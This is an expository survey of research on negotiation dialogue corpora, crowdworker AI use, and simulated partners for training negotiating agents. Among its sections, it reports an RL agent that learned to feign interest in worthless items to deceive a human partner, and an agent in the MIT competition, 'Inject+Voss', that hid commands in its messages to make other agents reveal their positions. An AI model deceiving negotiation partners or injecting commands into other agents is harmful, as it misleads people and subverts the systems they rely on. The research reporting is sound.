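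Participants then watched a training video about two art collectors. It recommended opening with a high offer, discussing preferences, showing emotion where appropriate and arguing from one's own needs. Chawla and colleagues included it because most people negotiate badly, and a system trained on their dialogues would learn their mistakes.

P1 then received a random priority order and wrote a reason for each item's place in it. P1 wrote that the group liked to go on runs, that food was a good mood booster, and that nobody cared for fire. Because the order is random, a player's goals don't depend on their personality, as they might if outdoor types could choose firewood. The written reasons give players something to discuss besides numbers and give researchers another check on honesty. For example, P2 told P1 that water was "a little important to us too", but had written before the chat that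 the group didn't drink water that often.

The two players took turns writing at least ten messages in total, and could add emoticons for happiness, sadness, anger and surprise. Without a minimum, they could have split the packages in three messages and collected the same fee. The average dialogue has 11.6 messages, so the minimum probably determined the length of many of them. Chawla and colleagues searched for words such as "turns", "messages" and "10" to remove talk about the task itself, which suggests that some players were counting messages to reach the minimum.

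In the camping dialogues, P2 entered the final division in a form and P1 accepted it, which left an unambiguous record for scoring. A player walked away in 36 of these dialogues. Lewis and colleagues had both players enter the deal separately and gave both zero if the entries differed. This exposes misunderstandings, but it also means that a mistake on the form counts as a failed negotiation.

The bonus that gave P1 a reason to care about water came immediately afterward. Finally, P1 rated how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their partner, and answered questions about P1's own priorities. Chawla and colleagues discarded dialogues in which players got their own priorities wrong, along with incomplete, offensive and very short ones. This made the corpus cleaner, but some of the incomplete dialogues may have been real breakdowns in which an annoyed player closed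 the window.

### Size and cost

The table compares the two corpora. The totals for text and payments are estimates from the published averages and rates.

| | Camping (CaSiNo) | Books, hats and balls (Deal or No Deal) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 1,030 | 5,808 |
| Total text | About 263,000 tokens | About 291,000 words |
| Different scenarios | 36 possible pairings of priority orders | 2,236 |
| Previous tasks required | 500 | 5,000 |
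| Payments to players | About $7,550 | $1,740 to $2,030 |

Lewis and colleagues' corpus has more than five times as many dialogues as the camping corpus but only slightly more text. It covers far more situations, with two or three dialogues for each. They kept 252 scenarios out of training to test whether a network could handle values it had never seen. The camping corpus has about 29 dialogues for each pairing of priority orders, so it is better suited to comparing how different people handle the same situation. However, only 846 people filled the 2,060 places in its 1,030 dialogues, so the average participant played more than twice.

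If each person averaged 20 points, the camping corpus would have cost about $7,550 before platform fees. Each player would earn $2 plus 20 × 8.33 cents, or $3.67, which comes to $7.33 per dialogue for 1,030 dialogues. Twenty points is a generous assumption, because with random priority orders the average pair would have to trade perfectly to reach it. If everyone scored 18, as in an even split, the total would still be about $7,210. Neither figure includes payments for discarded dialogues or the researchers' time.

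For the other corpus, paying each of the two players 15 cents per dialogue comes to $1,742. At most one player in each dialogue could earn the 5-cent bonus for a maximal score, so the total can't exceed $2,033. A camping dialogue cost more than 20 times as much as a dialogue in this corpus, but only four or five times as much per word.

### Labelling what people did

Chawla and colleagues then labelled 396 of the dialogues, with 4,615 messages, for nine negotiation strategies. Three researchers from the project did the work, and a message could have several labels or none. To check whether they were applying the labels in the same way, they compared their choices on ten dialogues using Krippendorff's alpha:

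α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The last three columns of the table show how strongly a player's use of a strategy, measured by how often they used it, correlates with their points, their satisfaction and how much their partner liked them. Correlations run from −1 to 1.

| Strategy | Messages | α | Own points | Own satisfaction | Partner's liking |
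|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 1,054 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Empathy with the partner's circumstances | 254 | 0.42 | – | – | – |
| Proposing a trade or joint effort | 579 | 0.42 | – | – | – |
| Saying that one doesn't need an item | 196 | 0.77 | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Asking about preferences | 377 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Arguing from one's own needs | 964 | 0.75 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
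| Arguing from other people's needs | 409 | 0.89 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Playing down the partner's needs | 131 | 0.72 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Appealing to fairness | 439 | 0.62 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.18 |

Annotators agreed most on arguments from other people's needs, which are easy to spot when someone mentions children. They agreed least on empathy and on proposals to work together, so Chawla and colleagues left these two out of the correlations. Even the higher agreement figures are rough, because the ten dialogues had only about 120 messages. At the rate found in the whole labelled set, only three or four of those messages would have been labelled as playing down the partner's needs.

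### Why the correlations don't show cause

All the correlations with strategies are weak. The strongest, −0.196, is between a player's appeals to fairness and how much that player liked the partner, and it accounts for less than 4% of the variation in liking. Still, players who made more small talk tended to like each other more, while competitive arguments were associated with lower ratings on both sides. Arguing from other people's needs was associated with fewer points for the partner (−0.17), but not with more points for the player who did it.

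People usually complain about fairness because they have received a bad offer, and the bad offer would lower their satisfaction even if they kept quiet. A hard negotiation may also last longer, leaving room for more arguments of every kind. These correlations therefore don't show that an agent should make small talk and never complain about fairness.

A few failed negotiations could explain some of the correlations with points. A pair that walks away gets 10 joint points, compared with 36 for an even split. If the labelled dialogues are typical, about 14 of them ended this way, and angry appeals to fairness were probably more common in those. Repeating the analysis on completed deals alone would show how much the correlations depend on the failures. Chawla and colleagues controlled for how much each pair could gain by trading, and the pattern mostly remained, but that doesn't rule out any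 of these explanations.

Partners also tended to use the same strategies. The correlation between their amounts of small talk was 0.77, and for the other strategies it ranged from 0.17 for asking about preferences to 0.36 for arguing from one's own needs. This makes it hard to separate the effect of one player's behavior from the effect of the partner's response. To establish cause, a researcher would have to randomly assign negotiators to use a strategy or not.

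Asking about preferences had almost no correlation with joint points (0.05), although the game seems designed to reward it. This doesn't show that asking is useless, because the video had told everyone to discuss preferences, players could share theirs without being asked, and the labelled dialogues contain nearly one such question each. Pairs did find at least some of the available trades, because their joint points correlated with the maximum they could have reached (0.43).

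### What a payoff table can't generate

A computer can score every possible deal, but it can't predict from the payoffs what a person who wants firewood will say about it. One participant wrote that they had arthritis and needed to keep warm. Others said they had two teenage boys to feed, or had used up their water on an overheated car. A camper with arthritis and one who likes bonfires would have the same payoff sheet, but a partner might respond to them very differently.

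Reasons like these help explain why participants who scored more points were not always more satisfied. The correlation between points and satisfaction was 0.38, so points accounted for only about 14% of the variation in satisfaction. One participant commented afterwards, "My partner had better reasons for needing the firewood". A model of negotiation based only on payoffs would count giving up the firewood simply as a loss.

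Players get no points for small talk, but about 23% of the labelled messages contain some. They asked each other how they were coping with the pandemic, and many said they had welcomed the chance to talk to someone.

*Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021) examines the emotions in the same corpus. About 15% of messages contain an emoticon, and nearly 80% of those messages use the happy one. Some players attached it to a tough offer, so it didn't always mean they were pleased. Players also complained without using an emoticon, as in "I am about to walk, you are being so unfair". A payoff table would record the offer behind that complaint only as a division of nine packages.

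The researchers used a language model trained on Twitter posts to score the emotion in each message, then tested whether these scores helped predict the final ratings. Personality and demographics alone explained 2.4% of the variation in satisfaction and 4.1% of the variation in liking. Adding both players' emotions raised these figures to 12.5% and 20.0%. Some of this is unsurprising, because a player who writes "unfair" is already expressing dissatisfaction. But an agent could use such remarks to change its offer during the negotiation, whereas the questionnaire comes afterwards. Average ratings were above 4 out of 5 for both questions, so the corpus has relatively few unhappy negotiators to learn from.

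### Newer corpora and angrier people

Later corpora fill some of the gaps. Zhan and colleagues list JobInterview (2021), with 2,639 dialogues, and NegoBar (2023), with 408 price negotiations that average nearly 36 turns. The jersey dispute described earlier comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the camping study's procedure and recruited 4,061 people from over 75 countries through Prolific, another site for finding paid participants. The reported counts work out to 1,656 dialogues between people and 749 with GPT-4, which was used when no human partner was available within seven minutes.

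After reading the story, each participant set their own priorities by dividing 100 points among four goals: the refund, an apology, the removal of the other side's review and keeping their own review. Their bonus depended on how many of those points they won. This lets people from different cultures care about different things, which random assignment would prevent. However, a player who understood the bonus rule could put most of the points on whatever looked easiest to get, and the researcher would record that as a sincere priority.

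About 18% of the disputes between people ended without agreement, compared with 3.5% of the camping negotiations. Hale and colleagues attribute the difference to anger and entrenched positions. Their dialogues fit this account, because in failed talks sellers tended to answer the buyer's anger with their own, and the buyer then became angrier still. However, GPT-4o scored the emotions, and the researchers had no human ratings to check its scores against. The payoffs may also have contributed, since walking away earned 70 cents in the dispute and 42 cents in the camping game, while the maximum bonus was $3 in both.

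### Whose negotiations these are

The camping participants were experienced online workers in the United States, about 74% of them White, who wrote in English to strangers they would never meet. KODIS recruited much more widely but also used English. None of these corpora can show how colleagues bargain when they have to work together the next day, or how people negotiate in a language with different rules of politeness.

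Because the players watched a training video, researchers can use the camping corpus to study what happens after somebody asks about preferences, but not to estimate how often untrained people would ask. The stakes were also small, since a player who conceded one top-priority package lost about 42 cents.

Despite the coaching, the participants are not expert negotiators. Zhan and colleagues note that people often miss what the other side implies and start out too optimistic. These habits are part of the data for a study of how people negotiate, but an agent that learns by imitation will learn them too.

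### Participants who may be using AI

Both older corpora predate ChatGPT, so there was little reason to doubt that the participants wrote their own messages. Anyone collecting new dialogues has to consider that a negotiator could paste the payoff sheet and the conversation into a chatbot and ask what to say next. The performance bonus gives them a reason to do so. If the chatbot is good at finding trades, people will appear better at finding them than they are.

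Estimates of how common this is vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting looked suspicious, for example because they copied a question and pasted in outside text. They flagged 83.7% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk and 8% of 50 on Prolific. All participants had approval rates above 98%, a stricter requirement than the camping study's 95%, so requiring a high approval rate did not keep out the flagged participants.

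A much larger study found less AI use. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 Prolific submissions. ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer in 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise in more than three years. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. The true rate for this group could be higher, because the histories covered only ChatGPT and about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month.

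The two Prolific figures are compatible. Xu and Malkin's 8% represents only four people, and their survey asked for written answers, while the 1% covers every kind of study. The larger study is the better guide to Prolific as a whole, but neither covered live negotiation. People may be less likely to consult a chatbot when a partner is waiting for a reply, or they may use the wait between messages to do it.

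A negotiation is also more exposed to AI use than a survey because it has two participants. If each independently uses AI with probability p, the share of dialogues with at least one AI user is 1 − (1 − p)². A rate of 1% would affect 2% of dialogues, 8% would affect 15%, and the Mechanical Turk rate would affect 97%.

Researchers have no reliable way to identify the affected dialogues afterwards. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study in which automatic classifiers, behavioural signs and participants' own reports gave different rates. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast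 completion, each named by 64%. But speed may be a poor clue, since the people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest. Of the researchers who had noticed AI-written responses, 14% said they had included them in their data without special treatment.

Blocking copy and paste worked poorly when Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk. They still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Asking people not to use AI may work better on Prolific, where none of the 50 people asked were flagged, but only four were flagged in the comparison group, so the difference could be chance.

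For a new negotiation corpus, recording typing and pasting with the participants' consent seems more useful than blocking pasting. Because a small group of workers accounts for most of the AI-assisted submissions, Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers on their record across many studies. The threat of losing pay is a weak deterrent at present, because researchers paid for all 60 submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions and a payment decision was on record. A researcher could also ask about AI use at the end, promise that the answer won't affect pay, and keep suspect dialogues in a separate, labelled set. The honest partner in a suspect dialogue should still get the full bonus.

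Amazon closed Mechanical Turk permanently on 30 September (Amazon, 2026), so new collections will have to use other sites. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), the company gave no specific reason, so blaming workers' use of AI would be a guess. Nobody can now repeat either of the older studies with the same pool of participants, and differences between old and new dialogues could come from the change in participants as well as the passage of time.

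## What artificial partners can and cannot replace

Replacing the human partner with a program saves money and avoids most recruitment problems. It also changes what the experiment measures, because an agent may learn to beat the program without getting better at bargaining with people. How much this matters depends on the kind of program and on who the agent will eventually negotiate with.

### Four kinds of artificial partner

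A scripted partner, such as the one in TERMS-Bench, follows rules a researcher wrote in advance. Given the same random numbers, it answers the same offers the same way every time. The researcher can therefore test two agents under identical conditions, or change only the partner's urgency to see its effect. People can't repeat themselves like this, because they remember the last round and get tired. But a script ignores any argument its author didn't plan for.

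In self-play, an agent negotiates with a copy of itself, so the researcher doesn't have to write rules for the partner. If both copies keep learning, the partner gets harder to beat as the agent improves. But the copies have the same habits, so they are unlikely to expose a weakness they share.

A language model can also take the place of a human participant. The researcher gives it a role, a payoff sheet and perhaps a personality, and it can respond to almost any argument in ordinary language. It is the most tempting substitute but also the hardest to check, because fluent writing doesn't show that it concedes, expresses anger or walks away when a person would.

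Finally, researchers can have a model write or rewrite the dialogues in a corpus. Mannekote, Dorr and Boyer (2023), in *Agreement Tracking for Multi-Issue Negotiation Dialogues*, made GPT-NegoChat by having GPT-3 reword 105 existing negotiations over a job offer. In the originals, people on Mechanical Turk played the employer and a program played the candidate using sentence templates, while a hidden person translated the employers' messages into a form the program could process. GPT-3 changed "I reject qa position", for example, to a sentence beginning "No, thank you".

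Annotators compared a tenth of the messages GPT-3 had rewritten with the originals. They found the rewrite more realistic in 78.4% of cases and equally realistic in 7%, and thought it kept the meaning in 91.4%. The corpus has 1,484 messages, so if the sample is typical, GPT-3 changed the meaning of about 128 of them, an average of more than one per dialogue. The corpus is still useful for training software to track what two parties have agreed, which is its intended purpose. It would be a poor guide to how candidates bargain, because a program made the candidate's decisions and GPT-3 determined the tone.

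Artificial partners allow experiments on a scale rarely possible with human participants. *PieArena* has 167 human sessions and more than 25,000 negotiations between language models. The MIT competition had 180,000 negotiations between agents, and paying people to play that many at the camping study's rates would have cost about $1.3 million.

Testing agents with artificial partners also avoids deceiving or insulting people. When Lewis and colleagues tested their agents on people, they told the participants that their partners were human, and few seem to have realised otherwise. With artificial partners, researchers can check whether an agent lies or becomes abusive before testing it on people.

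### How Lewis and colleagues used a simulated person

The 2017 experiments by Lewis and colleagues still show very clearly what can go wrong. The researchers first trained a network to imitate the human dialogues about books, hats and balls. Each dialogue became two examples, one from each player's side. An example contained the player's sheet, written as six numbers (the count and value of each type of item), followed by the conversation and the final division. The network learned to predict each word from the sheet and the words before it, and to predict the division from the finished conversation. Because it learned to predict both players' words, it could also stand in for the partner.

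In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a version of the network negotiated for points and adjusted itself according to the results. Its opponent was the original imitation network. After each simulated negotiation, every word that the learner had written received credit, roughly as follows:

credit for word t = 0.95^(T − t) × (score − average score)

T is the length of the dialogue, and the average covers earlier simulated negotiations. If the learner scores 8 when the average is 5, its final word gets a credit of 3 and a word 20 places earlier gets about 1.1. Training makes words with positive credit more likely in similar situations and words with negative credit less likely. The score doesn't directly show which sentence won the hats, but over 4,086 simulated negotiations, useful phrases should collect more credit than useless ones.

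Lewis and colleagues kept the opponent fixed because updating both networks made their language diverge from human language. They don't analyse why, but the reward may explain it, since two networks that adapt to each other can score well with any string of words that both treat as an offer, even if a person couldn't understand it. A fixed opponent responds only to the kind of English it learned from people, so the learner has to keep using something close to it. As a further safeguard, they gave the learner one round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

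The network plans during the conversation. Before each message, it drafts ten possible replies and simulates five complete continuations of the negotiation for each one, writing the partner's lines as well as its own. It then sends the reply with the best average result. Each message requires 50 simulated conversations, which no human partner could provide. Planning also corrects imitation's bias toward accepting offers. There are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so accepting is often the more probable reply even when a counteroffer would earn more.

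The table shows the agents' results against the fixed imitation network and against people. Each score gives the agent's average points first and its partner's second, counting failures as zero.

| Agent | Score against the imitation network | Agreement | Score against people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Self-play (reinforcement learning) | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
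| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Self-play and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

In simulation, the combined agent nearly doubled its opponent's score and reached a deal 94% of the time, but against people it earned no more than the plain imitation agent. The simulation was also no help in ranking the four agents. The rank correlation between their scores in simulation and with people was exactly zero, although four agents are too few to say much about simulations in general.

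### Why the strongest agent did worse with people

The combined agent earned 8.8 points per completed deal in simulation and 8.0 with people, so most of the drop in its overall score with people came from failed negotiations. People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to an opponent who wouldn't compromise. The simulated partner did this much less often, and both reinforcement learning and planning relied on that partner to predict the effects of being stubborn.

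The goal-driven agents had learned to reword the same demand on every turn, which worked better on the imitation network than on people. The network was trained on conversations between people, most of whom eventually compromised, so its training data probably contained few examples of how someone reacts to a repeatedly reworded demand. Its messages also lacked variety, since 76% of those it produced in self-play were word-for-word copies from the training data.

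The combined agent also tended to start a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this came from a pattern in the human data. Messages that begin with "I agree" usually come near the end of a dialogue, and the other player rarely continues to bargain after one. The simulated partner therefore treated these words as a sign that the negotiation was almost over. Human partners read the rest of the message and found it frustrating.

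The toughest agent closed the most deals in simulation but the fewest with people. A researcher with only the simulated results would have concluded that harder bargaining made deals more likely.

### How the agent came to feign interest

One of the published dialogues shows the bluffing that Lewis and colleagues found. The pool held four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and the other items were worth nothing. To its human partner, each book was worth 1 point, and each hat and the ball were worth 2.

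The agent first offered the ball in return for everything else, including four books that were worth nothing to it. The person refused and said the ball would earn them nothing, although their sheet gave it 2 points. The agent then said it needed the hats and offered the person the rest, including the books. The person accepted. The agent scored the maximum of 10 and the person scored 6.

The human players in the training data were generally honest, so imitation alone would make deceptive messages unlikely. Planning can still select such a message if the simulated dialogues that follow it end with more points, and reinforcement learning can make deception more common by reinforcing whatever words came before a high score. Neither method penalizes misleading the partner.

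Lewis and colleagues say that their agents learned to deceive, which they describe as a skill that requires guessing what the other side believes. The dialogue doesn't show that the network made such a guess, because an agent that asks for everything and then drops the items it doesn't need would produce the same exchange. A researcher could test whether the agent was using the books as bait by changing only the books' value and seeing how its opening demands changed. The effect on the person on the other side may be much the same whether or not the agent was using bait.

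### House prices and board games

Language models write far better than the 2017 network, so researchers have more reason to use them as stand-ins for people. Several recent studies have directly compared these models with people.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared existing human negotiations over a house with 100 self-play negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer could privately pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000, so an equal split would set the price at $230,000. To measure the timing of concessions, the researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers and calculated a rigidity index:

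rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

T is the number of rounds, and a is how sharply the curve bends. A value near 1 means the negotiator held firm for most of the talks and conceded in one short burst, while a value near 0 means they conceded steadily throughout.

| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
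| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

People typically settled in the middle, while two of the models typically settled at the lowest price the seller could accept. Three of the models often revealed their minimum early when playing the seller, against their instructions, which helps explain the low prices. GPT-4.1-mini paid the lowest possible price as a buyer, so the seller seems to have been the compliant one, although the researchers took the buyer's low rigidity as a sign that it was too compliant.

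The figures on opening offers need more caution. Shah and colleagues report a typical "anchor" of $225,000 for every model playing the buyer, compared with $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers. They describe the anchor in one place as the first offer and in another as the centre of the fitted curve. The second description fits the human numbers better, because if the anchors were first offers, buyers would typically have opened above the seller's price, leaving little to negotiate. The models clearly aimed lower than people did as buyers, but the figures don't show exactly where each side began.

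The researchers gave the models different alternatives and deadlines to strengthen or weaken one side. With full details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions, regardless of which side had the advantage, and GPT-4.1-nano's was always between $233,800 and $235,000. An agent practising against either model would learn that its bargaining position hardly matters. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which isn't enough to support so broad a claim.

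The board game Diplomacy tests tactics rather than prices. Seven players control European powers, negotiate in private and submit their moves simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 negotiation phases from online games between people and asked three open models to answer the last message a player had received. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 8B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and Magistral 24B. Another model labelled the replies for eight tactics, such as discussing a move, building rapport or apologising.

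Magistral came closest to the human mix of tactics, and the reasoning-trained Llama was furthest from it. All three models used reassurance and shared personal thoughts and feelings less than humans did. The gap in sharing personal thoughts is less certain because the automatic labels matched the experts' labels less well for that tactic than for most others.

Fine-tuning the models on 18,420 human messages narrowed the gaps, especially for rapport, compliments and apologies. The messages came from players during phases in which they had gained territory. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the fine-tuned models won more games. A model could use compliments as often as people do and still give them at the wrong moments. A study of single replies also can't show how a model would treat an ally over a whole game.

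### Anger and personality in the KODIS disputes

The jersey dispute in KODIS is a harder test for artificial partners because the participants start out angry. In 2025, Kwon and colleagues compared 248 disputes between people with 250 simulated disputes for each of four models. They gave the simulated buyers and sellers a mix of personalities and priorities that matched the human participants'. In the table, anger is the average intensity a classifier measured over the dialogue, and the last column is the average difference between the two sides' scores.

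| Negotiators | Walked away | Rounds | Anger | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 | 0.29 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 | 0.47 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 8.3 | 0.47 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 | 0.65 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 | 0.50 | 13.5 |

No model was the most similar to people in every respect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched them best in its mix of arguments about interests, rights and power, and in how unequal its deals were, but it also expressed the most anger and never walked away. Gemini walked away more often than people did. An agent that bargained aggressively might therefore look safe in tests against Claude and reckless in tests against Gemini.

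All four models expressed more anger than people did, which is surprising because such systems usually seem agreeable. Their anger also varied less between dialogues, while people differed widely. A partner that reproduces only the average will leave out unusually calm or hostile customers.

Researchers often try to restore this variety by writing a personality into the prompt. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompting a model to have a trait has the same effects as the trait does in a person. The study used the same 248 human disputes, 500 simulations with GPT-4o mini, and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

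More agreeable versions of all three models scored fewer points. Among people, none of the five personality traits had a statistically clear relationship with the score. The human sample may have been too small to show a modest effect, and the researchers built part of the difference into the simulations by making the apology's importance depend on the model's agreeableness. Even so, a tester who asks a model to play a disagreeable customer may get a much tougher bargainer than a disagreeable person would be. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, but none of the models reproduced this pattern.

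People and models also ordered their arguments differently. People tended to establish the facts first, such as what the advertisement had promised, then move on to their needs, proposals and concessions. The models mostly started with proposals and conceded earlier, though Claude came closest to the human pattern. An agent trained against the other models would get little practice at the stage where two angry people are arguing about what happened.

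### When people replaced a benchmark's simulated users

In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave that role to 451 people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The participants worked through the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then compared the participants' behaviour with that of 31 simulators.

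They combined the results into an index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores: communication style, how customers give information, how they handle uncertainty, how they react to errors, how closely the agent's success rate matches the rate with people, and how closely the customers' ratings match. For each measured behaviour, the likeness score is:

likeness = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of both rates)

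For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a likeness score of about 48. The best simulator overall, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the full index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. DeepSeek's weakest area was communication style, where it scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the tasks easier by giving more information at the start, staying polite and cooperating when the agent made mistakes. They also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of its human-likeness were higher by 55% of the rating scale, which is another reason to leave satisfaction questionnaires to people.

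The customer and the agent weren't negotiating and mostly wanted the same result. In a bargaining test, a partner that volunteers too much information could distort the results more, because it would make a poor negotiator look perceptive.

Better instructions don't necessarily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

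The negotiation comparisons used models from 2024 and 2025, so their results don't describe current systems. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, simulate people asking for help with coding or writing. They had a model describe each user's behaviour, sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. On their measure of distance, where 0 means identical, two sets of real users were 0.028 apart on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest general-purpose model, was 0.246 from real users on coding and 0.466 on writing. Larger models were not consistently closer than smaller ones from the same family. Asking for help with coding or writing is very different from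 bargaining, but the study gives little reason to assume that a stronger model will simulate people more realistically.

### When agents bargain only with other agents

If an agent will negotiate only with other agents, its practice partners need to resemble those agents rather than people. The MIT competition tested this situation directly.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 278 participants wrote instructions for agents, which negotiated with one another over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Each agent met every other agent twice. GPT-4.5 scored the instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness and forcefulness. The researchers then estimated how each quality was related to the results, holding the other constant.

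Warm agents earned more points and left their counterparts with a better impression, even though all the negotiators were programs. They did so mainly by reaching more deals. Among completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, while dominant agents earned more but caused more negotiations to end without a deal. Lewis and colleagues found a similar trade-off with people in 2017. Unlike the old imitation network, language models apparently fail to reach agreement with partners who push too hard.

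In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for warmth may have written better prompts in other ways. A stronger test would add or remove the friendly wording at random and keep the rest of each prompt the same.

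Some tactics in the competition depended on the other side being a program. An early version of the paper describes an agent called Inject+Voss, which hid commands in its messages to make its counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed them with a question from the negotiation author Chris Voss, "how am I supposed to do that?" It claimed more value than any other agent, but ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left. People would probably recognise the commands as inappropriate and refuse, so a company that tested its agent only against people could miss a serious weakness.

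The agent with the best combined results analyzed its goals and the other side's likely priorities at length before negotiating, and had safeguards to keep this analysis private. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for joint value, its own share and the impression it left.

The competition shows less about how its agents would do with people. Language models produced the ratings of how each counterpart felt. In a validation study, these ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with human ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. This suggests that the ratings contain some useful information. The researchers take it as evidence that their findings extend to people, but the correlation doesn't show that people would accept the same deals.

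Even the findings about agents may be narrow. All the agents in the competition ran on one model, and another company's model might respond differently to warmth or resist the hidden commands. The findings also may not apply when only one side is a program. MIT Sloan (2026) says that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, but a supplier may still have a person answering the messages.

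### How to tell when an artificial partner is misleading

Fairly simple checks would have revealed most of these failures. Several of these checks need only a corpus of recorded human dialogue or a few dozen participants.

1. **Run a small trial with people.** In 30 negotiations, an agreement rate of 94% should produce about 28 deals and a rate of 57% about 17. At Lewis and colleagues' rate of 15 cents a person, finding that difference would have cost $4.50. Ranking similar agents takes much longer, and separating average scores of 5.2 and 4.6 would probably need several hundred negotiations per agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing both easy and hard tasks for the human trial and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

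2. **Make the agent tougher and watch the agreement rate.** If the agent demands more and closes more deals, the partner is probably giving in too easily. The researcher should also compare the partner's walk-away rate with the rate in human dialogues from the same game.

3. **Provoke the partner.** A researcher can repeat one unreasonable demand five times, or simply ask for the partner's price limit. A partner that always stays, or always answers, will reward tactics that people would resist.

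4. **Change the partner's bargaining position.** Someone with a better outside offer should usually hold out for better terms. If the price doesn't move, as with GPT-4o-mini in the house sale, the partner can't test whether an agent recognises and uses an advantage.

5. **Switch to a different partner without retraining the agent.** If the agent's advantage disappears, it has probably learned to exploit one partner's habits. The replacement needs to behave differently, because Mehri and colleagues found that most of their simulators were similar to one another. Agreement among several of them is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Combining two simulators with complementary behaviour came closer to real users than either did alone.

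6. **Check the range of behaviour as well as the average.** The researcher can look for things that people do and the partner never does, such as writing two-word replies, and for things the partner does that people rarely do.

7. **Use separate human dialogues for adjusting the partner and for checking it.** Otherwise, the partner may match the people in the first set and still be wrong about everyone else. The second set should include different people and, if possible, different payoffs.

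## Why collect human-human dialogues before human-AI ones

Negotiation researchers have often recorded people bargaining with each other before having anyone negotiate with an agent. Lewis and colleagues did so to get examples for training a neural network, and Chawla and colleagues published their camping dialogues to help others build systems that negotiate with people. Other advantages of starting with human pairs must be inferred from how researchers used the data. None of these advantages is decisive, because people may bargain differently once they know their partner is a machine.

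### A baseline for the agent

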